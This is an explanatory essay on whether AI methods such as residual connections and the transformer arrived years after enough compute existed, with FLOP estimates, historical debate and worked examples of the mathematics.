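# AI breakthroughs that came later than the compute they needed

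## The claim that breakthroughs wait for compute

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Adjusting those numbers takes a great deal of calculation, called compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) relies on an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. It is natural to suppose that new methods arrive when the hardware can support them, and some forecasts use this assumption to date future AI capabilities.

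Several important methods may have come years after researchers could get enough compute for them. Residual connections (2015) made it possible to train very deep networks. The transformer (2017) is the design behind today's language models. Diffusion models (2015 to 2020) make images by removing noise step by step, and AlphaFold 2 (2020) predicts the shapes of proteins. To judge whether these methods did come late, we need to know what training involves, how to count the computation it uses, and what exactly a lack of compute is supposed to delay.

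### Networks, training and FLOP

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum (replacing negative values with zero, for instance). The results go to the next layer, and the last layer's output is the answer, perhaps the probability that the photograph shows a cat. A "deep" network is one with many layers.

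A new network has random weights, so its answers are worthless. Researchers therefore define a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are, and use calculus to work out how the loss L would change if each weight w went up slightly. They then move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − step size × ∂L/∂w

This procedure is gradient descent. Each step uses a small batch of examples, and a training run repeats the step thousands or millions of times. Trying a different arrangement of layers usually requires a new run from scratch, so experiments in this field need compute.

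The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. In a plain network each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per example. Working out the derivatives costs about twice as much again, so a run takes roughly 6 × weights × examples. Ten million weights and a billion examples come to 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. (Networks that reuse the same weights all over an image cost more per weight.)

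The compute needed to develop a technique can mean the total number of operations (FLOP) or the speed of the hardware in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated both for 36 techniques used in language models. A technique can require fast hardware but few total operations. ZeRO, a 2020 technique for spreading a model over many machines, took a negligible number of operations to develop, but its developers needed hardware with a combined speed of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to test it.

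### Moravec, Sutton and the strong claim

The roboticist Hans Moravec quantified the claim two decades before language models made it popular. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compared thirty years of computer vision programs by the computing power they needed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). One MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 to follow complex grey patches, and 100 to follow a road. He then compared vision programs with the human retina, and the retina with the whole brain, and estimated that human-level performance would take 100 million MIPS, which he expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s.

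From 1960 to 1990, general computer power grew 100,000-fold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and more groups shared them. AI results were disappointing throughout this period. After 1990, the power per program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and ideas that people had written off began to work. Computer chess, by contrast, had access to the largest machines all along because of its prestige, and chess programs kept improving. Moravec acknowledged that they needed "a handful of good ideas" as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences examined.

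The economist Robin Hanson questioned this claim in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He asked whether the pace of AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one in the field. If it depends on the typical one, firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers should speed up progress. Hanson also suspected a selection effect: the areas where progress had tracked hardware were the ones many researchers had avoided because they looked hardware-limited.

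Moravec answered with a toy model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get the hardware for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with a $10 million machine each get it in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, since "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He still called computer power the pacing factor under the conditions of the time, but his doubt was a large concession. It implies that the breakthrough should be expected later than the date when somebody could first afford the hardware.

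Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for good outcomes), is the other standard authority. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) starts from the falling price of computation. During a single research project, compute looks fixed, so researchers improve their systems by building in human knowledge of the problem. Over a slightly longer period, much more compute becomes available, and search and learning, which are general methods that can use it, overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concludes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation".

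The strong form of the claim is roughly that ideas are plentiful and many people are looking for them, but hardware on which a general method can beat a specialised one is scarce. On this view, once hardware is powerful enough, somebody will soon find the method, and it hardly matters who. The dates of breakthroughs therefore follow the price of computation, with small random delays.

I̶t is worth noticing how little of this last step comes from Sutton, though.

 

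*The Bitter Lesson* describes which methods win in the long run but doesn't explain when they appear. Its account of Go even counts against the claim that breakthroughs wait for compute. Researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, out of what Sutton describes as psychological commitment to one approach. A field with that commitment could leave a general method unused for years after it had enough compute to run it.

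### Three things that compute might hold back

The strong claim bundles several weaker ones, and a case that refutes one of them can leave the others standing.

Compute might limit discovery if finding an idea takes so many failed experiments that nobody can do it without a lot of compute. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, gives a general reason to take this seriously in *Technology as a Search Problem* (2026). He treats invention as a search through a space of possible designs so vast that inventors can test only a small fraction of it. Each experiment provides information that narrows the search. In machine learning the experiment is usually a training run, which requires compute. Theory and ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields also narrow the search. Potter credits the Wright brothers' success largely to their talent for gathering information.

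Alternatively, someone might have the idea, and perhaps publish it, but lack computers fast enough to show that it works. A network that is too small or trained too briefly can fail for reasons unrelated to its design. If this is what happens, we should be able to find old papers with the right idea and poor results.

The remaining possibility is that compute limits a new method's payoff. The method works on a small machine but performs worse there than the existing method, so nobody has a reason to switch. Moravec's history of text-reading software fits this well. Good programs of the late 1980s ran on 10-MIPS computers and used hand-built feature detectors, and programs that learned from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls such advances compute-dependent and notes that researchers may well find them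 first in small experiments, though the main benefits only appear at larger scale.

Each version of the claim requires a different measurement. For demonstration, it is training compute, the FLOP in the final training run. For discovery, it is development compute, which also includes every failed and unpublished experiment. For payoff, it is the scale at which the new method overtakes its rival. Suppose a group could have paid for a method's final run in 2010 and for the whole search in 2014, but could not have paid for the scale at which the method overtakes its rival until 2016. If the method appears in 2017, it is seven years late for demonstration, three years late for discovery and one year late for payoff.

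Development compute is the hardest of these to estimate, because hardly anyone publishes it. Barnett adds up the compute for the experiments that appear in each paper and calls the total a lower bound on what the researchers used. That total could still be more than they needed, since a group with less compute could have used it more sparingly.

### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare a new method with an old one, researchers ask how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one's result. That factor is the compute-equivalent gain. With invented numbers:

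- Small scale: the old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOP and the new one 5 × 10¹⁷ for the same result, so the gain is 2.
- Large scale: the old method needs 10²² FLOP and the new one 5 × 10²⁰, so the gain is 20.

A gain below 1 means the new method is worse, and the overtaking scale is where the gain passes 1. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. A method is scale-dependent if its gain grows with compute, as it does in this example. In their experiments, most improvements to language models gave modest gains that barely changed with scale. The switch to the transformer was the main exception.

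### Dating a method by its compute

Turning a FLOP count into a date takes one formula:

days needed = training FLOP ÷ (machines × peak FLOP/s × 0.3 × 86,400)

The last number is the number of seconds in a day. The 0.3 accounts for machines not running at their rated speed throughout a training run, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives 30% as a reasonable baseline. Well-resourced teams can do better. For example, Meta reached 38–43% training its language model Llama 3.1, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).

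The table uses manufacturers' rated speeds, rounded. A GPU is a graphics chip that does many calculations in parallel, and a TPU is a Google chip designed for neural networks.

| Machine | Year | Peak FLOP/s | FLOP per day at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop processor (Pentium 4, 3.8 GHz) | about 2005 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| GPU (NVIDIA GTX 580) | 2010 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| GPU (NVIDIA Titan X) | 2015 | 6.1 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
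| TPU v3, one chip | 2018 | 1.23 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The TPU figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the 32-bit arithmetic used for the other rows but usually precise enough for training. Each TPU v3 chip has two cores, and papers often count cores rather than chips.

Byte-pair encoding, which entered machine translation in 2016, splits rare words into common fragments so that a translation network can handle words it has never seen. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original paper took 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Eight GPUs from 2010 would need about 27 days to do that much computation. A single desktop processor from 2005 would need 63 years, and a thousand of them would need 23 days if they could all be kept in full use. The feasibility date, the earliest year in which a well-funded group could have afforded the compute, is therefore around 2010, and the lag is about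 six years. Most of that lag arose because the technique fixes a weakness of neural translation systems, which only became competitive around 2014.

These dates are very uncertain. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) lists some of the factors that a FLOP count leaves out, including memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can fetch data. Moravec ran into this problem in 1992 with the Connection Machine, a parallel computer whose version he used had 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while the workstation on his desk delivered 20.

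GPU speeds in the table doubled roughly every two and a half years between 2010 and 2015. At that pace, and with a fixed number of machines, a utilisation of 10% instead of 30% delays the feasibility date by about four years. A search that used a hundred times the compute of the final run would delay it by about seventeen. A calculated lag of three years may therefore be no lag at all, and even a long lag after the training compute became available is, by itself, weak evidence against the discovery version of the claim.

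### How long a lag needs explaining

Inventions don't appear the moment they become possible. Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of progress, models the delay in The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* He measures it from the point when an invention is both technically possible and worth paying for. Somebody then has to have the idea, get free of other work, find money and fail a few times. More researchers, faster communication and a bigger market all shorten the wait. Crawford finds a wait of many years unsurprising for a recent invention, and several decades unsurprising in the eighteenth or nineteenth century. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks allows ten to twenty years for a new research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.

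Almost nothing in modern AI is late by those standards, but Crawford's own factors suggest a stricter one here. Thousands of people work on the same few problems and read each other's papers within days, and an experiment may take a week and need no factory. Crawford also measures the lag until there is a practical product, whereas the lags here end at the first working demonstration. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but a fair one is that a lag of up to three years needs no special explanation, while one of five years or more does if many people were already working on the problem.

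The model may explain too much. Crawford could not think of a gap that it fails to explain, and a commenter on the essay objected that social context can account for any delay, which makes the model hard to falsify.

Crawford's companion essay, *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, sets a stricter standard of evidence, under which anyone who says that an invention could have come much earlier has to examine every part and process and rule each one out as the obstacle. Crawford had once described the wooden forerunner of the bicycle as a combination of ancient technologies, until a reader pointed out that it reportedly used brass ball bearings. For an AI method, counting FLOP can rule out only a lack of compute. The missing piece might still have been a dataset, some software, a minor trick for keeping training stable, or a chip that happened to suit the method.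 The researcher Sara Hooker calls this dependence on suitable hardware the hardware lottery.

To go beyond single anecdotes, Potter used the language model Claude to assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have appeared earlier. For most of them the answer was no, he reports in *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (2026), on his site Construction Physics. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) treats the results as reassuring, since most useful technologies seem to come fairly soon after they become possible. Powered flight, for example, needed a light, strong engine, so the earliest it could have come was the late 1880s, not long before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The exceptions include the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, which came long after they became possible.

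A language model can assess far more inventions than one historian could, using the same question for each, and Potter published the prompt and the outputs, so anyone can check a case that looks wrong. The dates are still judgements drawn from written history, and hindsight makes the path to each invention look shorter than it was. If the histories omit a prerequisite such as ball bearings, Claude's answer will probably omit it too, and asking again would tend to repeat the mistake. The scale is also coarse for studying AI. Marginal Revolution counts the Wright brothers as only just behind the earliest feasible date, though they flew about fifteen years after it, so a five-year lag would hardly register.

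## Residual connections (2015)

A residual connection adds the input of a few layers back to their output, which takes almost no computation. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, December 2015) made the idea famous. The paper describes networks of 152 layers trained to classify photographs, when the best networks of the year before had about 20. The smallest network in the paper would have taken about five days to train on a desktop computer of 2005.

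### Why depth was a problem

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, including the weights of the first layer. By the chain rule, that derivative contains one factor for each layer between the weight and the output. Suppose every factor is 0.8. After 20 layers the product is 0.8²⁰, about 0.012, and after 56 layers it is about 0.000004, so the early layers hardly move however wrong the network's answers are. This is the vanishing gradient problem. If every factor is 1.2 instead, the product after 56 layers is about 27,000, the steps become far too large, and training breaks down. (Real layers have matrices in place of these single numbers, but the products shrink and grow in much the same way.)

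A residual block replaces y = F(x) with

y = x + F(x)

where F is a short stack of ordinary layers, usually two or three. The derivative of the block is 1 + F′(x), and for a chain of blocks the product expands to

(1 + F₁′)(1 + F₂′)(1 + F₃′)… = 1 + (F₁′ + F₂′ + F₃′ + …) + products of two or more terms

The leading 1 comes from the path that runs through all the additions and none of the layers. It stays at 1 however many blocks there are. A 56-layer residual network has 27 blocks. If each F′ is only 0.01, the gradient at the bottom is 1.01²⁷, or about 1.3, times the gradient at the top. Without the added x, it would be 0.01²⁷ times the gradient at the top, which is effectively zero.

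That usual explanation of why residual connections work doesn't quite describe the problem the Microsoft team ran into, because the team already had two defences against vanishing gradients. The first, now called He initialisation, came from *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). It sets the size of the random starting weights so that signals neither grow nor shrink as they pass through layers of rectified units, which replace negative values with zero. The second was batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy had also published early in 2015. It rescales the signals inside the network to a standard average and spread for each batch of examples.

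With both in place, He and colleagues trained plain networks, without shortcuts, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The 56-layer network did worse than the 20-layer one even on the photographs it had trained on, an effect they called degradation. Memorisation could not be the cause, because a network that has memorised its examples does well on those and badly on new ones. The team also found that the gradients had healthy sizes, and judged vanishing gradients an "unlikely" explanation.

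The result is strange because a 56-layer network that matches the 20-layer one certainly exists. Adding 36 layers that pass their input along unchanged to the trained 20-layer network would leave its error the same. Gradient descent fails to find this solution or anything as good, apparently because a stack of ordinary layers has trouble learning to leave its input unchanged. A residual block can do this if the weights of F go to zero. The trained residual networks fit this account, since their layers generally made smaller changes to the signal than the layers of plain networks did. Very slow convergence was only a conjectured explanation for why plain networks degrade, and training for three times as many steps didn't fix the problem.

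### What the deeper networks achieved

The cleanest comparison uses ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. When He and colleagues deepened a plain network from 18 layers to 34, its error on new photographs rose from 27.9% to 28.5%. With residual connections, which added no weights, the same change reduced the error from 27.9% to 25.0%. At 18 layers, the residual connections barely changed accuracy, though they sped up early training.

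On CIFAR-10, the residual networks' error fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.97% at 56 and 6.43% at 110. A plain 110-layer network had an error above 60%. A residual network of 1,202 layers trained without difficulty but had an error of 7.93%, which the team attributed to too many weights for such a small dataset.

A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 3.57%. The contest counts an answer as wrong if the right label is not among the five best guesses. The winning error rates were 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014, according to *Deep Residual Learning*, the competition slides by He, Zhang and colleagues.

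The 152-layer network reached this accuracy with less arithmetic than VGG-19, a leading 19-layer network of 2014. It uses 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image, against 19.6 billion for VGG-19. (The paper labels these figures FLOPs. Counting a multiplication and an addition separately doubles both.) Anyone with enough computing power to train VGG-19 could therefore also have handled the new network's arithmetic.

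### Precursors and the priority dispute

Carrying a signal forward by addition was an old idea. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same layer at each step, so a hundred steps act like a hundred layers and the gradient vanishes in the same way. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's long short-term memory (LSTM) of 1997 avoids this with a memory cell that each step adds to:

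new memory = old memory + gated input

The derivative of the new memory with respect to the old one is 1, as it is along the shortcut of a residual block. Skip connections in ordinary networks are about as old as this memory design. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" cites textbooks from the 1990s that connect a network's input straight to its output, and work from 1998 that used shortcuts to keep signals and gradients centred on zero.

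The two lines met in May 2015, seven months before the residual network. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, took the gates of the LSTM and put them into a network that processes a single image:

y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

Here H is an ordinary layer and T is a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 for each unit. When T is 0 the layer copies its input, and when T is 1 it behaves like an ordinary layer. A negative initial bias in the gate makes every layer start by nearly copying its input.

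The first test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Srivastava and colleagues trained plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers with about the same number of weights per layer. The plain networks got much worse with depth, while the 100-layer highway network matched the 10-layer plain one. The fuller version of July, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), reported that the 100-layer highway network's loss was more than a hundred times lower than that of a similar plain network. Pilot networks of over 1,000 layers also began to train.

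Schmidhuber (2025) gives a timeline of the invention in *Who invented deep residual learning?* and notes that the residual network paper had become the most cited scientific article of the century. He argues that a residual network is a highway network with its gates held open, and that the additive path goes back to the recurrent networks of the 1990s.

The algebra partly supports this. If the two gates in the general highway formula are independent and both equal 1, the result is H(x) + x. But in the version that Srivastava and colleagues trained, the gates must sum to 1. If T is 0.1 in each of 56 layers, the direct path carries 0.9⁵⁶ of the signal, or about 0.3%. The gates vary by unit and by image, so some paths will carry much more. *Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, also treats the residual network as the special case with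 open gates. It notes, however, that training would be unlikely to reach that case because every gate has its own weights.

He and colleagues removed the gates from the highway layer, which eliminated about half its weights and kept the shortcut always open. They also showed that greater depth could improve accuracy. The earlier highway results had given no reason to expect better accuracy from 100 layers, since the best highway network on CIFAR-10 had 19 layers and an error of 7.54%, while a thinner one with 32 layers had an error of 8.80%. Schmidhuber has a good claim to credit for the mechanism, and the Microsoft team for the evidence that led to its wide adoption. The dispute has little effect on the date, since the first working demonstration came in 2015 either way.

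### The feasibility date

The 20-layer CIFAR-10 network trained for 64,000 steps of 128 images, or 8.2 million images in all. One image takes about 41 million multiply-adds on the way forward. Doubling this to count in FLOP, and tripling it to include the derivatives, gives

4.1 × 10⁷ × 2 × 3 × 8.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

The same arithmetic, with layer sizes and training schedules from He and colleagues and the machines of the previous section at 30% of peak speed, gives these times:

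| Network | Training FLOP | One desktop, about 2005 | Eight GPUs of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, CIFAR-10 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 5 days | 9 minutes |
| 56 layers, CIFAR-10 | 6.2 × 10¹⁵ | 16 days | 27 minutes |
| 34 layers, ImageNet | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 23 years | 10 days |
| 152 layers, ImageNet | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 73 years | 32 days |

The first row makes the case look slightly stronger than it is. A plain network still works at about 20 layers, so training one residual network of that depth would have convinced nobody. To see the effect, a researcher has to train plain and residual networks at both 20 and 56 layers. Those four runs would have taken 42 days on one desktop, or four days on ten. If the programs had reached 10% of peak speed instead of 30%, ten desktops would have needed about two weeks. A well-funded group could easily have afforded this in 2005.

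An experiment in 2005 could not have used CIFAR-10, which dates from 2009, but MNIST had been around since the late 1990s, and the highway experiment on it needed even less compute. Assuming a hundred passes through the 60,000 training images, a 100-layer highway network takes a little over an hour to train on the 2005 desktop. For the July paper, Srivastava and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of settings for each depth and each type of network. On the same assumption, that whole search would have taken one desktop about three weeks. This is the closest estimate of development compute that the published record allows, and it makes it unlikely that researchers in the 2000s lacked the compute to find the method. There may have been unpublished failed attempts, but eight GPUs from 2010 could have run even a search a hundred times larger in about two and a half days.

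The competition result did need faster hardware. When ImageNet's contest began in 2010, the 152-layer network would have taken about a month to train on eight GPUs of that year, if it had fit in their memory (3 GB at most). The 34-layer network, which already shows the benefit of the shortcuts, would have taken ten days.

The lag is therefore about ten years if digits count as a demonstration, six if the test has to be CIFAR-10, and five if it has to be ImageNet. All three reach the five-year mark, but that mark assumed many people were already working on the problem. The ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 did not use deep networks. Many people began working on them after a neural network won in 2012, and residual connections came only three years later.

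### Was the problem hidden?

One explanation for the delay is that researchers could not observe degradation, in which adding layers makes a network perform worse, until they could get deep networks to train at all. Kaiming He and colleagues describe it as appearing "when deeper networks are able to start converging". As late as December 2014, Adriana Romero and colleagues reported that ordinary training of thin networks with about 250,000 weights worked only up to five layers, and they needed a shallow "teacher" network to go deeper. Researchers facing that limit had no reason to ask why a 56-layer network that converged would perform worse than a 20-layer one. He initialisation and batch normalisation, which helped deeper networks converge, arrived early in 2015, and residual connections followed later that year.

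The explanation fits the timing but is too strong. Srivastava and colleagues saw plain networks get worse with depth on MNIST using careful initialisation and no batch normalisation. Kaiming He and Jian Sun had reported the effect earlier, in a December 2014 paper on networks with a fixed time budget, before either batch normalisation or He initialisation, the supposed prerequisites, had appeared. Initialisation schemes that keep signals at a steady size date back to 1998 and 2010, and He initialisation refined them for rectified units.

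A more basic objection is that nobody had to observe degradation to invent the remedy for it. The highway network was meant to address the general difficulty of training deep networks, which researchers had known about since the early 1990s, and its inventors took the idea from a 1997 design by one of them.

Residual connections may themselves have depended on batch normalisation. *Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) gives some reason to think so. Without it, standard starting weights give F(x) about the same variance as x, so adding the two roughly doubles the variance at every block. After 27 blocks the variance has grown by a factor of about 2²⁷, or 134 million, and the gradients explode. Someone who added shortcuts to a deep network in 2005 could easily have seen training fail and concluded that the idea was bad.

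The remedy takes very little computation, though. For blocks of two layers, Zhang and colleagues divide the starting weights inside the blocks by the square root of the number of blocks. With 27 blocks, that means multiplying them by 0.19. They found this step alone sufficient to train extremely deep residual networks without any normalisation. Their full recipe, which adds a few scalar parameters and starts some layers at zero, still worked at 10,000 layers, although they had enough compute for only one pass through the data at that depth. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer residual network reached an error of 7.24% with this recipe, against 6.61% with batch normalisation. Even with an older standard initialisation and no normalisation, the network reached 7.78% when trained more slowly. Batch normalisation made residual networks better and much easier to train, but they could be trained without it.

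The highway network's gates probably did the same job. A gate with an initial bias of −3 lets through only about 5% of H(x) at the start, so the signal can't double at each layer. This may be why the gated version came first and the simpler one appeared only after batch normalisation was available.

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, trained plain networks of 10,000 layers without residual connections or batch normalisation. They chose starting weights that preserve the length of every signal vector (orthogonal weights) and arranged them to preserve fine spatial detail through the layers. Little of this required modern tools. Their units used tanh, an old smooth function, and their method for building these orthogonal weights comes from a 1994 paper on wavelets. In principle, somebody could have trained a very deep plain network long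 before 2015 and studied its behaviour, but the theory for choosing the starting weights came late.

These networks could be trained, but they were not especially accurate. The 10,000-layer one classified 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and a 50-layer one that kept the images at full size reached 89.9%, compared with 93% for the 56-layer residual network. The comparison is loose, because Xiao and colleagues deliberately left out common aids such as lowering the step size during training. Still, their test results stopped improving somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers, and they suspect that residual connections improve what a network learns as well as making it trainable. If so, a researcher who had solved the training problem through initialisation alone would have gained little from the extra depth and might well have stopped there.

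The hidden-problem explanation seems right for the last year or two before 2015 but weak for the decade before that. In that earlier period, the LSTM's additive path had already been published, enough compute was available, and researchers knew that deep networks were hard to train. But they lacked a reliable method for setting initial weights and, before 2012, had little reason to want a 50-layer network.

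### Redesigns since 2024

The residual connection then stayed almost unchanged for a decade, including in the transformer. Researchers who recently tried to improve it had far more compute than anyone in 2015, so their attempts are a useful comparison.

In *Hyper-Connections* (2024), Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance replace the single path with several parallel streams and let the network learn how strongly to connect them. Each layer takes a mixture of the streams as input and writes its output back to them, and a small learned matrix mixes the streams between layers. The team reports significant improvements in language models and similar ones in vision.

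The learned matrix brings back the problem from the start of this section. The direct path in a residual network multiplies the signal by 1 at every layer, but with Hyper-Connections it multiplies the signal by a different matrix at each layer, and nothing keeps the product of these matrices near 1. Xie, Wei and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek measured this in a language model with 27 billion weights (*mHC*, 2025). The product amplified signals by up to 3,000 times, and the loss jumped at around step 12,000.

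Their manifold-constrained version (mHC) requires each mixing matrix to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to 1. Such a matrix takes weighted averages of the streams, so it cannot amplify them, and neither can any product of such matrices. In practice, the program alternately rescales the rows and columns 20 times, which approximates the constraint closely enough that the largest amplification fell to about 1.6.

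At 27 billion weights, mHC ended training with a loss 0.021 below that of ordinary residual connections. That sounds tiny, but the scores on some tests rose noticeably:

| Test | Ordinary residual | Hyper-Connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied hard reasoning tasks) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
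| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |

With four streams, training took 6.7% longer. Xie and colleagues also trained models of 3 and 9 billion weights. The advantage over ordinary residual connections was already present at 3 billion and shrank slightly as compute grew. This suggests that mHC does not need large scale to help, and that researchers could have seen its benefit without enough compute to train a 27-billion-weight model. Large runs mattered because they exposed the instability of the unconstrained version.

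DeepSeek has since used the method in its main models, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined one of them, a model with 284 billion weights and 43 layers. The streams exchange a modest amount of information in the first 22 layers. In the remaining 21, the mixing matrices stay close to the identity, so mixing leaves each stream nearly unchanged and the layers add to it, much as in the 2015 design.

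## The transformer (2017)

The transformer relates the words of a text to one another through a calculation called attention. Earlier designs, called recurrent networks, mostly read a text one word after another. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's public announcement of the design, described recurrent networks in August 2017 as still "at the core of the leading approaches" to language understanding. Eight graphics chips from 2010 could have trained the smaller of the two original transformers in less than two weeks, which suggests a lag of about seven years. However, much of that lag was in developing the transformer's parts, and for the first few of those years hardly anyone used neural networks for translation.

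### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A recurrent network turns each word into a list of numbers and keeps a running summary of what it has read, called the hidden state. At every word it computes

new state = g(A × old state + B × current word)

where A and B are matrices of learned weights and g is a simple function. To translate, one recurrent network (the encoder) reads the sentence, and a second (the decoder) starts from the encoder's final state and writes the translation word by word.

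The LSTM of 1997 added the memory cell described in the previous section. Its usual later form also has a forget gate:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

The network calculates each gate from the current word and its own previous output. With a forget gate near 1, information can survive for hundreds of steps.

The encoder still has to compress a sentence of any length into a fixed-size state. NVIDIA's developer site calls this a peculiar approach to compression, since a zip file grows roughly in proportion to the original file. Recurrence is also slow on parallel hardware because the network cannot start on word 50 until it has finished word 49, even if other processors are idle.

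### Attention on a three-word sentence

Attention gives every word direct access to every other word. The network multiplies each word's list of numbers by three learned matrices to get three new lists, called the query, key and value. The match between one word's query and another word's key determines how much of the second word's value goes into the result for the first.

In the example sentence "Mary hurt herself", the word being updated is "herself", whose query is (2, 1). The numbers here are invented, but a trained network would compute them using its learned matrices.

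| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.9 | 0.73 | (10, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| herself | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.1 | 0.18 | (5, 5) |

The dot product (multiply matching entries and add) scores each pair. The softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the total, 23.1. The output for "herself" is the weighted average of the values, about (8.2, 1.8). This is mostly Mary's value, so the network has linked "herself" to Mary.

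For all words together, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, explain the division by √d. If the entries of a query and a key are random with variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With the 64 entries they used, scores of 8 or −8 would be common, the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one word, and the gradients would almost vanish.

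In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. Each layer of the transformer runs eight such calculations, called heads, in parallel, so that different heads can track different relations. After attention, a small ordinary network processes each word separately. Both parts have residual connections and a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Because attention ignores word order, the designers added a pattern of sines and cosines to each word's numbers to mark its position.

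### Why it trains in parallel

No entry in the table depends on having finished an earlier word. One matrix multiplication produces all the queries, and another compares them with all the keys. The decoder works the same way in training, because the correct translation is already available. A mask sets the scores of later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so the network cannot copy the answer. A trained transformer still has to generate new text one word at a time.

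Vaswani and colleagues compare recurrent and self-attention layers on a sequence of n words, each represented by d numbers. A recurrent layer needs n steps in sequence and about n × d² operations. A self-attention layer needs a fixed number of steps and about n² × d operations. For a 50-word sentence and d = 512, that is about 13 million operations for the recurrent layer and 1.3 million for the self-attention layer, leaving out constant factors and the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values. Self-attention needs more operations than recurrence when the text is longer than 512 words. It also shortens the path between distant words from up to n steps to one, which makes long-range relations easier to learn.

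Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors, gave a more physical explanation in an interview, The Batch's *AI Transformed*. Modern chips do arithmetic faster than they move data. When an LSTM multiplies one state by a weight matrix, the chip spends 99% of the time reading the matrix from memory. Processing many sentences at once lets the chip use each read for all of them, but their intermediate results fill up the memory. Once the chip has read a weight, a transformer can use it on a whole sequence.

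Part of the transformer's advantage therefore depends on the hardware. That part is large on a GPU but would have been much smaller on the desktop processors of 2005, which had little parallel capacity to leave unused.

### From fast weights to attention alone

The oldest relative of this design is the fast weight programmer, which Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. In it, one network writes the weights of another while reading a sequence. For each item it produces a key k and a value v and updates a weight matrix W:

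new W = old W + v kᵀ

Multiplying W by a query q then gives

W q = v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + v₃(k₃ · q) + …

This is attention with the raw dot products as weights and no softmax. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) shows that, apart from normalisation, the 1991 system is formally equivalent to linear transformers, which are recent variants that simplify the softmax to save computation.

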